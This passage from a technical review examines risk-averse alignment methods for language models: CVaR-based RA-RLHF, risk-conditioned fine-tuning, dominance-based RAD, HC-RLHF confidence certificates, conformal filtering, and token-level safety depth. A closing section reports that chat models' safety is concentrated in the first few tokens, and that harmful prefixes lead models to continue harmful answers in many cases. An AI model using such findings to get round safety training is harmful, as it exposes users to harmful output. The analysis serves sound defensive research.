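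The schedule comes from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which uses a maze to show what goes wrong without it. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes points, 32 on average. This route has the highest average return, but a long detour has the best CVaR. A learner trained only on the worst 5% of episodes sees those where the agent met the guard or never reached the target. Successful detours score too well to be included, so the learner never discovers that route. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

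They also identify a case where learning stops altogether. Suppose a share β of rollouts all get the same lowest score, and β is larger than α. The quantile then equals that score, so R − q_α is zero for every rollout in the tail, and the indicator is zero for the rest. In the maze, 90% of one CVaR-trained agent's episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and had identical scores. With N rollouts per batch, the probability of escaping such a plateau within n steps is at most

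n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, that is below one in ten million even after a million steps.

Training is unlikely to stall completely in RA-RLHF's own tasks, because a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. It could easily stall with a pass/fail checker. If 30% of answers fail, CVaR at 20% is zero, and it stays zero for a slightly better policy. The milder problem does affect text generation. If the lowest-scoring continuations of a hostile review all stay hostile, PPO never trains on one that turned the review around. Chaudhary and colleagues also guard against this by starting from a model fine-tuned on positive text. Entropic weights, which are also used to train agents, avoid the sharp cut-off because every rollout keeps some weight.

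It is unclear how much the schedule matters for language models. Shortening the full-batch phase from 30 iterations to 1 raised the average score on movie reviews slightly, from 1.57 to 1.62. But the batch still shrank gradually afterwards, so this did not test training on only the worst responses from the start.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

The models are small and old. They are the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, from 2021. Neither is a chat assistant, and every task is to continue a text. On IMDB, the model gets the opening of a movie review and should continue it with positive sentiment. On Jigsaw (comments from Wikipedia talk pages) and RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from the web), it should continue without toxicity. The same sentiment or toxicity classifier supplies the reward and scores the results.

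| Model and task | Method | Average score | Score on the worst prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDB | RLHF | – | −1.16 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | RA-RLHF | – | −0.44 | 47.4 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw | RLHF | – | 1.69 | – |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw | RA-RLHF | – | 2.06 | – |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | RLHF | 4.29 | 2.56 | 147.3 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | RA-RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |
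| GPT-J, IMDB | RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| GPT-J, IMDB | RA-RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |

Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale. RA-RLHF does better on the worst prompts in every comparison. Across three training runs, the gap is much larger than the noise on the two toxicity tasks. The gap is less certain on IMDB, where the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.51. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data and used batches of 8 and a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy to save memory.

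Fluency seems to suffer only slightly. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text, rises by 4–7% on human-written positive text. The share of distinct words in the output falls by about 0.01, and the share of distinct word pairs stays level or rises. None of these metrics captures whether a continuation makes sense. One prompt ends "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", and RA-RLHF's model continues "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier's score rises from −2.99 for the prompt to +0.69 for the continuation, which counts as a success by the measure in the table even though the continuation clashes with the rest of the review.

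The most puzzling result is that RA-RLHF beats ordinary RLHF on the average, which ordinary RLHF is trained to maximise, in both cases where the table reports one. On IMDB with GPT-2, moving α from 40% to 20% raised RA-RLHF's average further, from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. A fully trained RLHF model should not have a lower average than RA-RLHF at the same drift. Probably the friendly prompts already scored near the top and the hostile ones had more room to improve, so concentrating on the hostile ones sped up learning. If so, RLHF with extra hostile prompts, more training or a weaker drift penalty might have done just as well. Chaudhary and colleagues don't make these comparisons, so the results don't show that CVaR itself is responsible for the higher averages.

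### Hard prompts or unlucky samples

A risk level of 40%, or the 20% used for Jigsaw, includes far more than the "rare but significant events" that motivate the method. The selected responses may not be rare failures. In each iteration, RA-RLHF draws 128 prompts, samples one response to each and ranks all 128 responses together. A low score can come from a hostile prompt or from an unlucky sample on an ordinary one, and one response per prompt isn't enough to tell which.

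Greenberg and colleagues separate these two sources of variation, which they call conditions and actions. They want training to concentrate on bad conditions while still including good actions, and their full method has a sampler that draws bad conditions more often. RA-RLHF uses their schedule but not their sampler. For a language model, the conditions are the prompts and the actions are the sampled tokens.

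Suppose 80% of the prompts sent to an assistant are routine medical questions and 20% are angry messages. On routine questions, the assistant scores 5 on 99% of its responses and −5 on the other 1%, where it gets a dose wrong. The reward model dislikes the whole tone of the angry exchanges and gives every reply −6. A pooled CVaR at 20% covers exactly the replies to angry messages. The wrong doses never enter the tail, even when the batch contains one. The alternative is to compute CVaR for each prompt separately, over many possible responses, and then average over prompts. Two possible improvements show how far the two measures can diverge:

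| Assistant | Pooled CVaR at 20% | Average of per-prompt CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −6 | 2.4 |
| No more wrong doses | −6 | 2.8 |
| Replies to angry messages score −5 | −5 | 2.6 |

Eliminating the wrong doses does not improve an assistant's score on the pooled measure, which ranks an assistant with slightly nicer replies to angry people above one that gets the doses right. The per-prompt measure reverses this ranking. The only mathematical difference is that the pooled measure uses one threshold for all prompts, while the per-prompt measure uses a separate threshold for each.

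The pooled tail would include the wrong doses if they scored below −6, so whether it includes them depends on how scores compare across prompts. RA-RLHF's classifiers at least score all texts on one scale, unlike Bradley–Terry reward models.

Training on hard prompts is still a reasonable aim. Chaudhary and colleagues worry about the minority of users who send toxic prompts, and they describe the narrowing batch as a way to focus on "hazardous prompts". Their evaluation also focuses on prompts. For IMDB, the "worst prompts" in the results table are those whose own text scored −2.5 or lower, and the reported figure is a plain average over the responses to them. That average doesn't show how often a model still produced a terrible response, either to those prompts or to ordinary ones.

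### One policy with an adjustable risk level

Liu and colleagues describe RA-RLHF's objective as the per-prompt version, which doesn't match its algorithm. Their own method, Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning, published in September 2026, does give each prompt its own threshold. Its main purpose is flexibility: a developer who trains RA-RLHF at 10% and later wants 40% has to train again. The risk-conditioned policy π(y|x, α) takes the risk level as an input, and training maximises the average over prompts and risk levels of

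CVaR_α(r(x, y) − κ log [π(y|x, α)/π_ref(y|x)])

A small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and risk level. At α = 10%, each response that scores above the predicted threshold raises it by one unit, and each response that scores below lowers it by nine. These changes balance when 10% of responses score below the threshold. The policy update then weights responses much as the exact CVaR gradient does, but uses this learned threshold instead of the batch quantile. Each step uses 32 responses to each of 8 prompts, which is enough to distinguish a hard prompt from an unlucky sample.

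Liu and colleagues feed α into the model by adding five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A separate small network mixes the five sets according to α. For Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count. Stating the risk level in the prompt instead gave weaker control.

They trained at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested at the levels in between. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the lowest-scoring share, so this evaluation does measure the tail over samples. The Safe-RLHF task uses the negative of a cost model's harm score as its reward. For Pythia-70M, the results at the lowest and highest of the main unseen levels were:

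| Policy | Safe-RLHF, 20% | Safe-RLHF, 80% | IMDB, 20% | IMDB, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Mixture of two RA-RLHF policies | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single policy interpolates well, nearly matching separate models trained at exactly the test level. Results were also close when a language model judged the responses, with the separate models winning 49–56% of comparisons. Blending the token scores of two trained policies does worse. If a cautious policy and a permissive one each give a balanced answer only 1% of the time, an even blend can still give it only about 5% of the time.

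Changing the input level also changes behaviour in the expected direction. With the evaluation fixed at the worst 20% of responses, raising the input level from 16% to 46% lowered the Safe-RLHF score from 8.55 to 6.12. A policy trained only at 10%, 30% and 50% scored slightly lower when extrapolating to 80% than one trained on the full set of levels (9.01 compared with 9.19), but the difference is within the noise.

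Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall at unseen α levels is at most ε + 2Lh, where ε is its largest shortfall at the trained levels, h is the biggest gap between those levels, and L limits how fast CVaR can change with α. But L is at least the full range of drift-adjusted rewards divided by the smallest α. With h = 0.2 and a smallest α of 0.1, the bound is at least four times that range, so it guarantees nothing, and only the experiments support interpolation.

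It is less clear that anyone needs an adjustable risk level. On Safe-RLHF, the fixed policy trained at 10% comes within 0.06 of the adjustable one at every main test level, and on RealToxicityPrompts within 0.003. IMDB has a larger gap at 80%, but the standard deviations there are 0.20 or more. The stated reason for choosing a higher α is that too much caution makes a model less helpful. But the Safe-RLHF reward covers only harmlessness, and no experiment measures helpfulness, so the most cautious policy isn't penalized for being unhelpful.

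The results for larger models raise a more serious doubt. Liu and colleagues also report results for Pythia-2.8B and, on Safe-RLHF only, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Safe-RLHF, the five fixed-level Pythia-2.8B policies each score exactly 0.05 more than their Pythia-70M counterparts at all four test levels. The difference is always exactly 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. For Llama, 18 of the 20 differences are exactly 0.11 and the other two are 0.12. Separate training runs, with standard deviations of around 0.2 on Safe-RLHF, should not produce such nearly constant differences. It is also strange that Llama before this training, already an assistant taught to decline harmful requests, scores only 0.13 above the raw Pythia-70M at the 20% level. Until someone explains the pattern, the results for the three models should count as at most one independent set.

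Liu and colleagues say they have no general rule for choosing α. They note that energy applications often use levels from 10% down to 1%, but neither they nor Chaudhary and colleagues train below 10%. Only about a quarter of 32-response groups would include a response from the worst 1%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this shortage by sampling low-reward responses more often.

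## Comparing whole cost distributions: alignment by stochastic dominance

To use CVaR, a developer has to pick a fraction of responses, such as the worst 5%, and the measure excludes the rest. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues published in March 2026, compares the trained model's costs with the reference policy's costs across the whole distribution. If costs fall at every level, from the mildest responses to the worst, a developer doesn't need to choose one measure of risk first.

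### Dominance and spectral risk

Let Q_π(u) be the u-quantile of the cost of policy π's responses, so that at most 1% of responses cost more than Q_π(0.99). The policy improves on the reference in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if

Q_π(u) ≤ Q_ref(u) for every u between 0 and 1

This means that whatever cost someone considers intolerable, π exceeds it no more often than the reference does. Anyone who prefers lower costs should therefore prefer π, however cautious they are.

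Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked this way. Assistant A from the earlier example scores 1 on 99% of its responses and −50 on the rest, while assistant B always scores 0.45. A is better at 99% of quantile levels and worse at the others, so neither dominates. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) describes exact dominance as often too demanding, because a payoff with any chance of falling below a fixed benchmark cannot dominate that benchmark. Exact dominance is easier to achieve in RAD, where the benchmark is a language model that also sometimes produces very bad responses.

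Dominance also compares the overall distribution of costs, not the costs on individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask about drug doses, where the reference policy's responses have a cost of 1, and half ask for insults, where they have a cost of 5. A policy with a cost of 5 on the dose prompts and 1 on the insult prompts has the same distribution, so it passes the dominance test even though its advice on doses is much worse.

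A spectral risk measure turns the quantiles into one number by taking a weighted average:

ρ_w(C) = the integral of w(u) Q_C(u) for u from 0 to 1

The weights w(u) are never negative and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α and zero elsewhere gives CVaR at α. Acerbi introduced the family in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* and showed that these measures are coherent if the weights also never decrease as outcomes get worse. *SlideVaR* (2019) notes that VaR belongs to the wider group of weighted quantiles, with all its weight at one level. VaR gives no weight to anything worse, so it fails Acerbi's condition. Acerbi considered the choice among coherent weightings subjective.

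If π dominates the reference, Q_π(u) is no higher than the reference's value at any level u, so every spectral risk measure is also no higher for π. Chittepu and colleagues tried seven weightings. The last column below gives the share of each weighting that falls on the worst 10% of responses.

| Weighting | w(u) | Share on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the mean) | 1 | 10% |
| Wang | proportional to Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.7) | 14% |
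| Linear | 2u | 19% |
| Power | 3u² | 27% |
| Exponential | 3 exp(3u)/(exp(3) − 1) | 27% |
| VaR | bell curve of width 0.1 around u = 0.9 | 41% |
| CVaR at 10% | 10 above u = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 100% |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Most of these weightings are fairly mild. The worst 1% of responses gets about 3% of the weight under the power and exponential versions, and 10% under CVaR.

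### How RAD trains a model

Two quantities describe how the cost distribution has moved:

Drop_w = the integral of w(u) max(Q_ref(u) − Q_π(u), 0)

Rise_w = the integral of w(u) max(Q_π(u) − Q_ref(u), 0)

Drop_w sums over the quantiles that improved, and Rise_w sums over those that got worse. RAD maximises reward minus the usual drift penalty, subject to Drop_w ≥ g, where the developer chooses g.

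At each step, the algorithm samples responses, scores them with the cost model and computes the cost quantiles at N fixed levels. These N numbers, called particles, approximate the full cost distribution. A second set represents the reference policy's cost distribution.

RAD then computes Drop as an optimal transport problem. Optimal transport rearranges one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, given a penalty for each move. Here the penalty for moving probability from a learned cost x to a reference cost y is max(y − x, 0), and the minimum total penalty equals the unweighted Drop. This use of transport comes from *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), which compares a model's log-ratios on chosen and rejected responses. The paper points out that in one dimension, the best plan pairs the values of the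 two distributions in ascending order, so sorting solves the problem exactly.

Chittepu and colleagues solve a smoothed version instead:

minimise Σ P_ij max(y_j − x_i, 0) − χ H(P)

P_ij is the amount of probability moved from x_i to y_j, H is the entropy of the plan, which favours spreading probability over many moves, and χ is 0.01. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts from the matrix exp(−price/χ) and alternately rescales its rows and columns until each sums to 1/N. The result varies smoothly with the particles, which helps in computing gradients. RAD may not need this algorithm, because its particles are already in order and the average of max(y_i − x_i, 0) gives the unsmoothed Drop directly. The derivative of that average with respect to x_i is −1/N where the learned quantile is below the reference and 0 where it is above.

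The last ingredient is the effect of the model's parameters on each quantile. If F is the cumulative distribution of costs and f its density, the exact gradient is

∇x_i = −∇F(x_i)/f(x_i)

The density is hard to estimate, so RAD leaves it out. Each sampled response with cost C then receives its drift-adjusted reward plus a bonus:

λ Σ s_i w(u_i) 1{C ≤ x_i}

Here s_i is the negative derivative of Drop, so it is about 1/N at the quantiles that have improved. The multiplier λ rises while Drop_w is below g and falls once it is above g. Ordinary policy-gradient training then updates the model using the adjusted rewards, with two responses per prompt, each serving as the other's baseline.

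Once all the quantiles have improved, the bonus depends only on a response's rank. Under the CVaR weighting, the 90% of responses with the lowest cost get the full bonus λ, and the bonus falls steadily to zero across the worst 10%. The worst response gets no bonus, whether its cost is slightly higher than the next worst or fifty points higher. Ignoring severity in this way is an advantage because cost models learn severity poorly from comparisons, but it departs from the exact CVaR gradient.

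Leaving out the density also weakens the emphasis on the tail. The shortcut comes from *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which constrains one quantile at a time, so the missing factor only rescales the penalty and the multiplier can compensate. RAD adds up many quantiles, so the missing factors change their relative weights. If costs are ten times denser around the median than around the 99th percentile, the exact gradient gives the 99th percentile ten times more weight, relative to the median, than RAD does.

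### A worse tail can satisfy the constraint

Dominance requires Rise to be zero, whereas RAD requires Drop to be large and puts no limit on Rise. Suppose the reference policy always costs 1, while the learned policy costs 0 on 99% of its responses and 10 on the other 1%. With equal weights, Drop is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The learned policy therefore meets any threshold up to 0.99, even though its worst responses cost ten times as much as any of the reference's.

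Weighting the tail more heavily does not close the gap. With weights for CVaR at 5%, the learned policy is better by 1 at the levels from 95% to 99% and worse by 9 above that:

Drop_w = 20 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.8

Rise_w = 20 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.8

The policy passes a threshold of 0.5, yet its CVaR at 5% has doubled from 1 to 2.

This doesn't contradict the paper's theorem, which rests on an identity:

ρ_w(C_ref) − ρ_w(C_π) = Drop_w − Rise_w

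Here 1 − 2 = 0.8 − 1.8. If Drop_w is at least g, it follows that

ρ_w(C_π) ≤ ρ_w(C_ref) − g + Rise_w

The promised improvement of g is therefore certain only if Rise_w is zero, meaning that no quantile with positive weight got worse. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and say that Rise_w typically approaches zero as training converges, but their tables report only Drop_w − Rise_w, so readers can't check whether it does.

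The training signal does little to correct a quantile that has become worse. In the example, a response with cost 0 gets a bonus of 0.99λ and one with cost 10 gets none, so training still favours the harmless response. But a response with cost 3 also gets none, so the policy gets no bonus for making its worst responses milder. If g is 0.9, the policy already meets the constraint, so λ falls and even the bonus for the harmless response shrinks.

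If training only lowered the average cost, subject to the drift penalty, the exact RLHF solution would make high costs rarer on every prompt, and dominance would follow automatically. But training also raises the reward, which can make a harmful answer more likely despite its cost if the answer looks helpful.

The constraint looks easy to repair. Requiring Drop_w − Rise_w ≥ g would limit the chosen spectral risk measure exactly, and the learned policy in the example would fail this requirement under the CVaR weighting. Another option is to penalise Rise directly, much as Melnyk and colleagues penalise the quantiles at which dominance fails. "Almost" dominance is a compromise that caps the violations at a fraction γ of the improvements. With equal weights, Rise in the example is 9% of Drop, so the policy would be rejected at γ = 5% but accepted at γ = 10%. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and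 colleagues, 2025) lets users require improvements at particular quantiles. A separate requirement at the 99.5% level would catch the failure here, because gains elsewhere could not offset it.

### Results by weighting

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the BeaverTails data, with three runs per weighting. The reference policy was the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Its average cost was about 0, so they set g to 10 for RAD and gave the Safe RLHF baseline an average-cost limit of −10. This comparison is fairer than one with a baseline limit of 0.

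They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful response from each pair.

| Model | Safe responses, by cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss | Reward against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 11.5 / 20.4 / 68.1% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, uniform | 92 ± 5% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% | similar |
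| RAD, Wang | 96 ± 0% | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% | similar |
| RAD, linear | 94 ± 3% | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% | lower |
| RAD, power | 96 ± 1% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% | similar |
| RAD, exponential | 96 ± 1% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% | similar |
| RAD, VaR | 88 ± 10% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% | lower |
| RAD, CVaR at 10% | 97 ± 0% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% | lower |

The uniform and VaR versions of RAD averaged slightly fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes RAD as consistently producing more than the baselines. The power and exponential versions look like the best compromise because they produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF, did better on HarmBench and kept a similar reward. The HarmBench lead is clearest for the power version, where it is large compared with the variation between runs.

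The CVaR version provides the best evidence that the weighting matters. Relative to the reference, its CVaR at 10% fell by about two thirds more than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost fell by about 8% less and its responses won fewer comparisons on reward. A risk-averse objective should trade a worse average for a better tail, and RA-RLHF's results never showed that trade. These figures measure Drop_w − Rise_w, so in these runs any worsening within the worst 10% was smaller than the improvement, but costs in the worst 0.1% could still have risen.

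The results for the other weightings are less convincing. The exponential version reduced the spectral risk it targets about 18% more than Safe RLHF did, but the linear and VaR versions did no better than Safe RLHF on theirs.

Chittepu and colleagues describe training the cost model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, without the safety labels that gave Safe RLHF's costs a meaningful zero. A cost below zero therefore doesn't reliably mean "safe", so the percentages of safe responses need some caution. Quantiles pooled across prompts have the same problem. The comparison also changes both the constraint and the training algorithm, since RAD uses no critic and the Safe RLHF baseline does. HarmBench avoids the cost model, but its win rates only show how often one response was less harmful than another, not how bad the worst responses were.

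### Confidence about an average

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, comes from some of the same researchers as RAD and predates it by nine months. It addresses a different uncertainty, which is that a model may appear to meet its cost limit only because the sampled prompts happened to be easy. HC-RLHF therefore sets aside some prompts for a final test.

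During training, it imposes a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K depends on the sample sizes and on δ, the chance of error that the developer accepts. With the published settings it comes to about 0.5, if all 128 responses in a batch count. The test then computes an upper confidence bound from n fresh prompts:

mean cost + t × standard deviation/√n

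where t is the (1 − δ)-quantile of Student's t distribution. If the bound is at or below τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

The theorem guarantees that the probability of the algorithm returning a model whose true average cost is above τ is at most δ. It assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution and that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. It also defines harm by the cost model's scores.

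None of this limits the tail of the cost distribution. The policy with a cost of 0 on 99% of responses and 10 on the rest has an average cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 10%, its upper bound is typically about 0.12, so it would easily pass a limit of 1. More test prompts would bring the bound closer to 0.1 and make the developer more certain of the average, but the developer can learn little about the failures from the average. The standard deviation in the training limit discourages spread, but unusually safe responses count as spread too.

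Very rare failures can also undermine confidence in the average. If one response in 10,000 is disastrous, a test on 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing none, in which case neither the mean nor the standard deviation reflects the risk. Such a failure would push the average over the limit only if its cost were enormous. Learned cost models rarely produce scores that large, so the certificate would usually be correct, but the average it certifies would barely reflect the disastrous responses.

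HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials with δ = 10%, just enough trials to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. But every candidate passed the safety test, so these trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. In single runs at five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. A language-model judge rated the HC-RLHF version of Llama 3.2-3B more harmless than the Safe RLHF version on 46% of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29%. HC-RLHF's pessimistic training limit may explain much of its advantage. A Safe RLHF model with its limit lowered by the same margin would have been a useful comparison.

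*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to control tail risk with high confidence by deriving upper confidence bounds for CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. The method leaves the model unchanged and filters its output with an automatic harm score. Human ratings on a calibration set determine the cut-off, which is the highest score for which the upper bound on CVaR stays within the target at that score and at every lower one. In use, the system samples responses until one scores below the cut-off, or declines to answer.

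They tested this on toxicity, with Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts. A toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it provided the automatic scores. On held-out prompts, the CVaR of the filtered responses stayed within the target for tails of 50%, 25% and 10%. The guarantee still held when the automatic scores were less accurate, but the system had to draw more samples per answer. The guarantee holds for large calibration sets and, like HC-RLHF's, only while the mix of prompts stays the same. HC-RLHF's final test could use a bound of this kind in place of its bound on the mean, and would then certify a tail average. However, the 6,000-prompt calibration set used here would supply only about six examples of the worst 0.1% of responses.

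## How risk adds up from token to token

RA-RLHF and RAD apply their risk measures to finished responses. Zhang and colleagues object that methods of this kind ignore that a model writes one token at a time. The objection is wrong about the best policy under the standard objective, which is the same whether training optimises over whole responses or next tokens. It has more force when training falls short of that policy or when the objective includes a risk measure.

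### One best policy, written two ways

The chain rule of probability splits the drift penalty by token:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[Σ KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t))]

where the prefix s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before position t, and the average is over responses that π itself writes. The reward doesn't split like this, but the best policy does. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues give equations for it that work backwards from the end of the response. A finished response has its reward as its value. With no other rewards, an unfinished response with prefix s has the value

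V(s) = κ log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(V(s, a)/κ)

where the sum runs over every possible next token a, and (s, a) is the prefix with a added. The best policy then chooses the next token with probability

π_best(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((V(s, a) − V(s))/κ)

Multiply these probabilities along a response and the values of the intermediate prefixes cancel, which leaves

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/κ)

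This is the response-level solution from which DPO is derived, with V(x) = κ log Z(x). A policy that is optimal for whole responses is therefore also optimal at each token, given everything that might follow.

Suppose the reference policy answers a question about a drug by naming a dose half the time and telling the user to check the label the other half. Referring the user to the label scores 0. A right dose scores 2 and a wrong one scores −8, and the reference policy gets the dose right 80% of the time. Both openings therefore have an average score of 0 under the reference policy. But with κ = 2, the opening that leads to a dose has a value of 2 log(0.8 exp(1) + 0.2 exp(−4)) ≈ 1.56, because the trained policy can steer away from the wrong dose later. The best policy names a dose 69% of the time and gets it wrong in 0.17% of those cases. Wrong doses fall from 10% of all answers to 0.12%,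 and the response-level formula gives the same figure.

The log-ratio κ log [π_best/π_ref] for each token equals V(s, a) − V(s), the change in value that the token causes. In the example, it is +0.63 for starting to name a dose and −9.56 for naming the wrong one, so nearly all the loss in value comes from the token that makes the answer wrong. DPO fits these log-ratios, which explains the credit assignment that Rafailov and colleagues observed in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors. A few such examples don't show how reliably DPO assigns credit.

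Scoring every token doesn't necessarily change the best policy. If Φ is any function of the prefix that is zero for finished responses, we can add Φ(s, a) − Φ(s) to the reward for each token a that follows a prefix s. Over a full response, these additions sum to −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt x.

### Where training falls short of the best policy

Real training stops well before the exact solution, and at that point token-level objectives have advantages besides faster credit assignment. They can allow more drift at some positions than at others, and they can require good behaviour after prefixes that the model almost never generates.

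Prefixes that rarely occur barely affect the standard objective, even if they begin harmful answers. If a trained model starts a harmful answer once in a million responses, and completing it scores 50 points less than backing out, always completing it lowers the objective by only 0.00005. A model that matched the exact solution would still back out, because the solution's formula reweights the continuations of every prefix. But an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would hardly ever encounter the mistake.

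Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. Using harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, they measured how much each chat model's next-token probabilities differed from its base model's at each position in the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Opening with a refusal has a strong effect even without safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when its answers had to begin with one of five refusal phrases.

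Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers don't start with harmful text and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own responses, and once these reliably open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings left to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a more general cause, arguing that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their updates on early positions.

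The theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning and DPO make small updates at late positions when a model tends to continue an answer the way it began. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as safe mainly in their first few tokens, but it cites the 2024 result for this, so it adds little evidence about the newest models.

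Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. One reduced harmful output by changing only the training data, without a risk measure or a token-level objective. They retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model's difference from the base model then extended to much later token positions. When an answer already contained 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the original model went on to produce harmful content in 42–57% of cases, compared with 3–5% for the retrained model. The retrained model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness was 49.5%, down from 51.8%.

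The other remedy is a token-level objective for developers who fine-tune a chat model on their own data. It minimises

−E[Σ (2/κ_t) log σ(κ_t log [π(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)])]

where π_ref is the original chat model and each position has its own drift weight κ_t. Training begins like ordinary fine-tuning, but a token's influence shrinks as it becomes likelier than it was under the chat model. Qi and colleagues set κ_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. At κ_t = 2, a token that has become ten times likelier keeps only 2% of its original weight in the update, compared with 89% at κ_t = 0.1.

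Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constraint, the rate was 3.2%, and the summary score was 50.1 instead of 51.7. There was less to gain on school mathematics, where the constraint reduced the rate of harmful answers from 3.3% to 2.0% but also reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma's rate of harmful answers stayed below 3% on the ordinary datasets with or without the constraint. A single constraint weight for the whole response could not protect the opening while leaving the rest free to change. But the method preserves a tendency to refuse in the first few tokens, whereas training on the recovery examples makes the model more likely to refuse later in the response as well.

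### Static and nested risk on two tokens

With a risk-averse objective, measuring risk token by token instead of over whole responses can change what the model is trained to optimize. Suppose a response has two tokens, and each independently has a 10% chance of adding a cost of 1. The total cost is 0 with probability 81%, 1 with probability 18% and 2 with probability 1%. A static risk measure depends only on the distribution of this total. The worst 10% of responses consists of the 1% that cost 2 and another 9% that cost 1, so the static CVaR at 10% is (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1.

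A nested risk measure works backwards. After the first token, the worst 10% of what can follow is a cost of 1, whatever the first token was. Seen from the start, the worst 10% of first tokens cost 1, and the nested measure adds the 1 already assigned to what follows. The result is 2, the cost of a response that occurs 1% of the time. Longer responses widen the gap:

| Measure | 2 tokens | 100 tokens |
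|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 10 |
| Static CVaR at 10% | 1.1 | about 15.5 |
| Nested CVaR at 10% | 2 | 100 |
| Entropic risk at β = 1, static or nested | 0.32 | 15.9 |

Over 100 tokens, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and static CVaR accounts for this. Nested CVaR assumes the worst 10% at every token. Its value of 100 corresponds to a response in which every token goes wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 10^100.

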